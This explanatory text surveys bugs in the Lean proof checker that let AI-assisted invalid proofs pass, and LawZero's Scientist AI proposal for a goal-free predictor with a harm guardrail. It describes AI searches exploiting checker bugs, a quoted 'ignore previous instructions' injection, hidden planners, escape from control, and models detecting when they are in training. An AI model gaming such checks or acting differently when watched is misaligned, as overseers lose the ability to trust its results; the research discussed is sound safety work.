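The formal proof can also differ from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying text. An AI can repair or replace a faulty step to make its code compile. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument is sound.

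### Bugs in the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Another programmer reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could derive any statement. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

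The invalid proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda examined the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept the faulty expression there. Two checkers with unrelated bugs would rarely accept the same bad proof by accident, but a search for proofs that pass both would target the cases where both fail. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

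Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, responded that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel. De Moura soon had some counterevidence. A researcher at OpenAI used AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every bug the search found. But these bugs came from deliberate tests, not from proofs that anyone had believed.

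Other parts of the software can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security researcher Marc Ilunga (2026), describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The bug made a nonsensical one-page proof appear with the marks that indicate success, although the kernel was not at fault. It affected versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. Independent kernels that don't run on Lean's own software were therefore an important part of the certification.

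Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche as its main example, a checker that Claude wrote under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that the underlying set theory is. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure, but not in the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore had AI translate the checker into another language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same procedure. A compiler bug would now go unnoticed only if it affected both languages' compilers.

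The proofs are growing quickly. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't work at that size. If people respond by checking less, they will lose much of the protection.

AI systems have become good at finding bugs in checkers, but there is little evidence that they exploit these bugs without being asked. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Evolved programs have exploited weak tests without being asked, so developers have good reason to fix bugs in checkers before a long search finds one.

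### How the search ran and who uses the result

A kernel would accept a valid proof even if the system had broken into other people's computers to find it. A search for a large proof could also use the extra hardware that worried Bostrom. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code can in theory delete files while it compiles.

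Yudkowsky's sealed chamber and Drexler's restarts deal with the searcher's behavior, but a kernel does not. A developer who gives a general agent internet access while it looks for proofs therefore needs to restrict and monitor it like any other agent.

Checking doesn't limit misuse either. If someone proved that a new method could quickly factor the large numbers that protect encrypted messages, the proof would be as valid for a thief as for a mathematician, and a more reliable checker would only make the thief more confident that the method works.

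## Scientist AI, a general predictor designed to have no goals

A proof checker lets people rely on a theorem prover they don't trust, but most questions have no such checker. No short program can confirm that a drug will work or that a bank will fail. Scientist AI is a proposal for a general predictor that people could trust on such questions because of how developers would train it. The predictor would not be narrow, so it may know about harmful plans and how well they would work. The argument for its safety, based on a version of Armstrong's question about testing, is that training never tests or rewards an answer for its effects on the world.

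### From oracles to Scientist AI

An oracle AI is a system that only answers questions. Yudkowsky's one-bit prover was an extreme version, and in 2012 Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a paper on how to control and use an oracle. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that earlier work of this kind starts with a finished superintelligence and tries to contain it. If that system has goals, it still has a reason to choose answers that help it get out. They propose to train the AI "within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

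Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped invent modern neural networks, leads the work on Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the original plan for a system with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use the system to speed up research, including research on safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

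LawZero's *Research* page says agency rests on affordances (ways of affecting the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible and very little of the other two. In the Singapore group's scheme, that puts it beside Karnofsky's AGI in tool form, so Bostrom's objection about powerful search applies to it too. The 2026 paper tries to answer that kind of objection mathematically.

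### Recording who said what

Language models first learn to continue text written by people who had goals, told lies and wanted to stay alive. Developers then train the models on human approval, which rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them. Bengio and colleagues think both steps can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that no designer specified.

The first remedy is to change the data. Software would turn every source into a statement that is true as recorded. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but the dataset would record only that the society said this in 2025. Even "Hello!" would become a true statement once the record included who said it. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the dataset as plain facts.

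The predictor still has to estimate whether each claim is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record, and these must always include the claim itself. If a journal publishes the claim that a drug works, one possible explanation is that the drug does work.

A made-up example shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose the drug has a 10% chance of working before any reports, and a journal would report success 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each independent report of success multiplies the odds that the drug works by four, so three reports raise the probability to 88%. If the second and third journals copied the first, their reports add no evidence and the probability is 31%. A system that imitates text would learn to repeat the claim in both cases.

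### A target that does not depend on the answers

Developers fix the dataset $D_n$, which contains $n$ records, before training begins. Training then pushes the predictor $Q$ towards the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n).$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favors simpler theories. The posterior is the probability of $y$, given $x$, that a perfect reasoner would reach from the prior and the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for questions about the whole world, so the predictor is a neural network that approximates it. The training loss $J(Q)$ measures how far the network's answers are from the posterior and is zero only if every answer matches it.

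An honest predictor, in this sense, gives answers that follow only from the prior and the data. It can still be wrong if the data are misleading. But a manipulative answer that differs from the posterior always increases the loss, so no policy that is pernicious in Armstrong's sense can have the best score. This is why Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power, while agents tend to become more dangerous.

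That reasoning applies to a predictor that has reached the exact optimum, and no real predictor will. A network close to the optimum could still make small errors where errors are dangerous, and most of the 2026 paper is about how likely that is.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, the training process penalizes it for predicting a disaster inaccurately, but doesn't reward or penalize it for giving an answer that causes one.

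Suppose a predictor publishes an alarming forecast about a bank, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the predictor for being right, they would teach it to cause bank failures. Bengio and colleagues' rules forbid developers to use the outcome in the current training run, or to use accuracy after release to choose between saved versions of the predictor. Developers may add the bank's failure to a larger dataset for a later run, as an ordinary record.

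The formal definition relies on relabeling the future. Let $\sigma$ be any rearrangement of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. The training loss must satisfy

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

for every such $\sigma$, where $\sigma Q$ is the predictor with its questions relabeled in the same way. If training favored predictors that made a coin land heads, swapping the labels would change their scores and break the equation. The rule for updating the network must have the same symmetry.

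The paper illustrates this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Publishing a forecast of a 75% chance of a rise makes a rise 75% likely. A predictor with a goal could use such forecasts to steer the number to 5, which would require pushing it upward from both 3 and −3. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat up and down as mirror images, so if it pushes upward at 3, it must push downward equally hard at −3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point.

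It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries a real harm would break. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical question but don't analyze it. They also apply the requirement only to training, because an untrained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail the test.

Developers could break the rule without writing any forbidden code, just by keeping the systems that score best, as in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. A company that keeps or drops versions of its predictor depending on whether customers like the answers is selecting for consequences in much the same way. The rule would therefore have to cover business decisions as well as software.

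### A guardrail that withholds answers

Before the system releases an answer, separate code asks the predictor how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm $H$. It withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\ge\alpha,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logarithm of the odds and $\alpha$ is a limit that people choose.

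With $\alpha=1$, the guardrail blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. If the harm has a one-in-a-million chance without the answer, the guardrail blocks answers that raise it to about 2.7 in a million or more. If the chance is already 10%, the guardrail allows answers that raise it to about 23%. The same limit therefore allows much larger absolute increases in risk for common harms than for rare disasters.

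Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may be false when a doctor needs an urgent warning about a drug. Small risks can also add up. The guardrail allows 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, but if their effects accumulate, together they multiply the odds by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore set another limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on the added risk from the whole deployment.

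The guardrail also depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor underestimates the harm of particular dangerous answers, the guardrail can let them through, so anyone arguing that the system is safe has to show that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Bengio and colleagues' argument covers harms such as a system escaping human control or concentrating wealth and power in one actor's hands. One mistaken answer would rarely be enough to cause such harm. The predictor would have to judge many harmful steps to be safe, across many conversations, while staying accurate enough elsewhere for people to keep using it.

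Bengio and colleagues next claim that few predictors have this exact pattern of errors. They compare predictors with about the same training loss, a group they call a loss band. A predictor can be wrong by a given amount in many ways, and nearly all of them are useless for carrying out a particular harmful plan.

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of predictors in the band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

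The last claim is that training doesn't select for these rare predictors. Consequence-invariance removes any reward for harmful effects, so training could favor dangerous predictors only by accident, if it rewarded some other feature that happens to correlate with danger.

The weakest point is the independence of the errors. If a predictor wrongly predicted that constant reassurance never harms anyone, that one mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a thousand made that mistake, one in a thousand would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the chatbot figures are only illustrative. They also concede in an appendix that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors line up with changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

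### The bound

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues combines the last two claims. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, using it behind the guardrail would add more risk of $H$ than $A_{\text{safe}}$ allows. If untrained networks, whose parameters are still random, are grouped into bands by loss, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits enrichment, the factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

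After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed this bound.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one untrained predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most a thousand. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing, even though dangerous predictors are just as rare before training.

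Nobody knows the real values, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is especially hard to measure for good predictors, because a network with random numbers almost never predicts well. A commenter under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a forum post that announced the 2025 paper, described drawing a network's numbers at random until its loss is low, a procedure very close to what $R_{\text{shell}}$ measures. The commenter doubted that people would consider this safer than ordinary training, which is only an intuition but conflicts with the one in the paper.

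Researchers could try to refute the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ is too large, but finding none would be much weaker evidence in the argument's favor.

### What the paper proves and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues are careful to separate their theorems from their assumptions. The table lists the most important of each.

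| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, provided that training has a finite limit on enrichment |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band | Informal argument |
| Training enriches them only a little | Informal argument |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would keep total risk within $A_{\text{safe}}$ | Assumed |
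| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Software can separate facts from claims | Required, but the paper gives no complete method |

A simpler result does not depend on enrichment being small. If the predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not show that a predictor still some distance from the limit is safe.

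The paper excludes misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, agents built on the predictor, interactions between several predictors, and attacks through hostile questions or deliberately chosen training data. By Bengio's own estimate, misuse is a large risk to leave out. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent the latter.

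### Hidden planners and unspoken knowledge

A network trained only to predict could learn to plan, as the Sokoban network did, and might pursue a goal that its training never rewarded. Planning could improve its predictions, since predicting what people will do often means working out what they would plan.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. To cause serious harm, a hidden planner would still have to distort many estimates of risk, which would increase the loss, and training wouldn't reward the resulting harm. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but a hidden planner is the sort of single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. If planning ability improves accuracy, training could also favor it and make dangerous predictors more common by accident. Bengio and colleagues include this kind of effect in $C_{\text{bad}}$ and propose comparing predictors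 with similar losses to test whether anything the training software can detect, such as the size of its updates, helps to identify the dangerous ones.

Another objection is that a network may contain information that its answers don't reveal, as Leela's network did. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI partly addresses this by making the reasoning explicit. The Explainer writes its reasons as sentences, the predictor gives each a probability, and those probabilities help determine the answer. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent and the loss goes up.

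This can't reach knowledge that the network can't express in sentences, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they haven't fully solved the problem. They add that the bound doesn't need a full solution, because it counts harmful patterns of answers whatever their cause. That is correct, but the safety case then relies even more on two numbers that nobody has measured.

### The difficulty of labeling facts and claims

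Software must first sort an enormous amount of text into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software must achieve, but not how. If it processed a billion records and wrongly labeled one claim in ten thousand as a fact, the dataset would contain 100,000 unsupported "facts". To deal with such errors, they propose labeling ordinary sources as claims by default, checking the data for suspicious entries, and having the system withhold answers when it is uncertain.

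The boundary between verified facts and claims is hard to draw even for uncontroversial statements. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. But it also says that scientific theories should enter the dataset as someone's claims, and no single measurement shows the Earth's orbit directly. Misclassifying a statement like this would be harmless, but the same mistake could do harm with a disputed medical finding.

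If nearly everything outside science is a claim, the predictor may also never learn what a plain factual question means in those subjects. It might answer "Was the minister honest?" with what people usually say about the minister. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to prevent this because it makes the predictor estimate the truth behind every claim. They also expect one underlying fact to explain many reports better than a separate explanation for each. They present these as assumptions to test, for example by checking whether the predictor answers consistently when somebody rephrases or translates a question.

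Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true at all. The system can record that somebody called torture wrong without settling that dispute, but the paper doesn't claim that the system will discover moral truths. People therefore have to decide what counts as harm before the guardrail can estimate it.

Labeling should make the predictor less likely than an ordinary language model to follow instructions embedded in the text it processes. A web page that contains "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that the page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to provide only partial protection.

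### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can make itself true, as in the bank example. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. This removes the opportunity to manipulate, but the forecast then describes a world where nobody reads it, and it may be badly wrong once people do.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues instead treat publication as an action with effects of its own. The system looks for a number $q$ that stays correct after people see it:

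$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\ \text{the system publishes } q\bigr).$$

More than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose that publishing a 2% chance of failure keeps customers calm, so the chance really is 2%, while publishing 90% makes them panic, so the chance really is 90%. Accuracy then doesn't determine which forecast to publish. In the paper's design, separate code makes the choice using written rules that people can inspect, such as choosing the forecast that leads to less harm.

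Sometimes every possible forecast is wrong because people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts at least a 50% chance of a jam, which lowers the true chance from 90% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. The paper's rule is to publish the forecast with the smallest error. Here that is 50%, which is still 40 percentage points too high.

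This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor would secretly choose which future to bring about, but somebody still has to choose. The system as a whole then affects the outcome on purpose, and its safety depends on whoever writes the rules.

### Whether a predictor is different from an agent

Critics of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questioned the distinction between predictors and agents. One commenter pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player, with no change to the program itself, as soon as somebody uses its output to choose moves.

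Another commenter replied that what matters is how developers select outputs. At one extreme, they might train a system on a company's share price over several years, which would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. At the other, they score each answer directly and ignore its effects. The critic agreed that the proposal moves in the safer direction, but thought its protections would fail with superhuman abilities. This fits the 2026 paper fairly well, since consequence-invariance describes the safe end of that range and the bound leaves open the possibility that a dangerous predictor could still appear by accident.

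The same critic thought a very capable system might choose between several world models that all fit the data but give different answers. In theory the system has no such choice, because the posterior gives each model a definite weight. But a real network only approximates those weights, which leaves it some freedom, and the people checking it might not notice how it used that freedom. The critic also argued that predictions about a world without the AI would stop being safe if several systems colluded. The 2026 paper leaves interacting predictors for future work.

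*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that if somebody asks Scientist AI how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. An honest system could still give this answer, because building an agent may be the most effective method. The guardrail could withhold the answer if it recognized the danger. Otherwise, the person who reads it decides whether to act on it, as with any other tool.

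The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. For example, ice cream sales and drownings both rise in summer, but those figures alone don't show whether banning ice cream would reduce drownings. A commenter replied that a system can get useful clues without acting, since causes come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The dataset could also include experiments that humans have run. The predictor would then depend on others to run the right experiments, which might make it slower than an agent that can run its own.

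### Competition from agents

Bengio accepts much of Gwern's argument that people will prefer agents. He told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents and that he should have explained earlier how a predictor helps. In the short term, he proposes using a predictor as a guardrail, so that a company can monitor its existing agents without giving them up.

In the longer term, Bengio proposes building an agent from the predictor. A program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He believes the same kind of mathematics can provide similar guarantees for such an agent. The July 2026 paper doesn't establish this, and it says training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to remove.

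People who don't care about the guarantees can also easily build an agent this way. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what to do next, carry out the answer, and report what happened. A short script might be enough to do this, as with Drexler's combinations of safe components.

Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because its training concentrates on what is true, though this can't be settled without a working system. Wiblin doubted that it would be more capable, because the leading companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

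### LawZero's progress by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). According to the notes to Wiblin's interview, it raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Developers could reuse much of the technology and data behind current models, but Bengio and colleagues say the predictor itself should not start from an existing language model, even though that would save money.

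Support grew after LawZero released the safety paper on July 2, 2026. Later that month, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). That is a large sum for a safety project but much less than the billions a full-scale model would need.

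The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed tests of the assumptions and is already working on agents built from the predictor. One proposed experiment would retrain an existing language model on labeled facts and claims, then compare its honesty and reasoning with those of ordinary models. This could show whether the labeling works, but the result would not directly apply to a predictor trained from scratch.

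LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models read a particular sentence, then asked the models to identify the sentence. According to LawZero's research page, all the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This matters for any safety case that relies on a system behaving the same way in training and in use. However, the study tested ordinary language models, not versions of Scientist AI.
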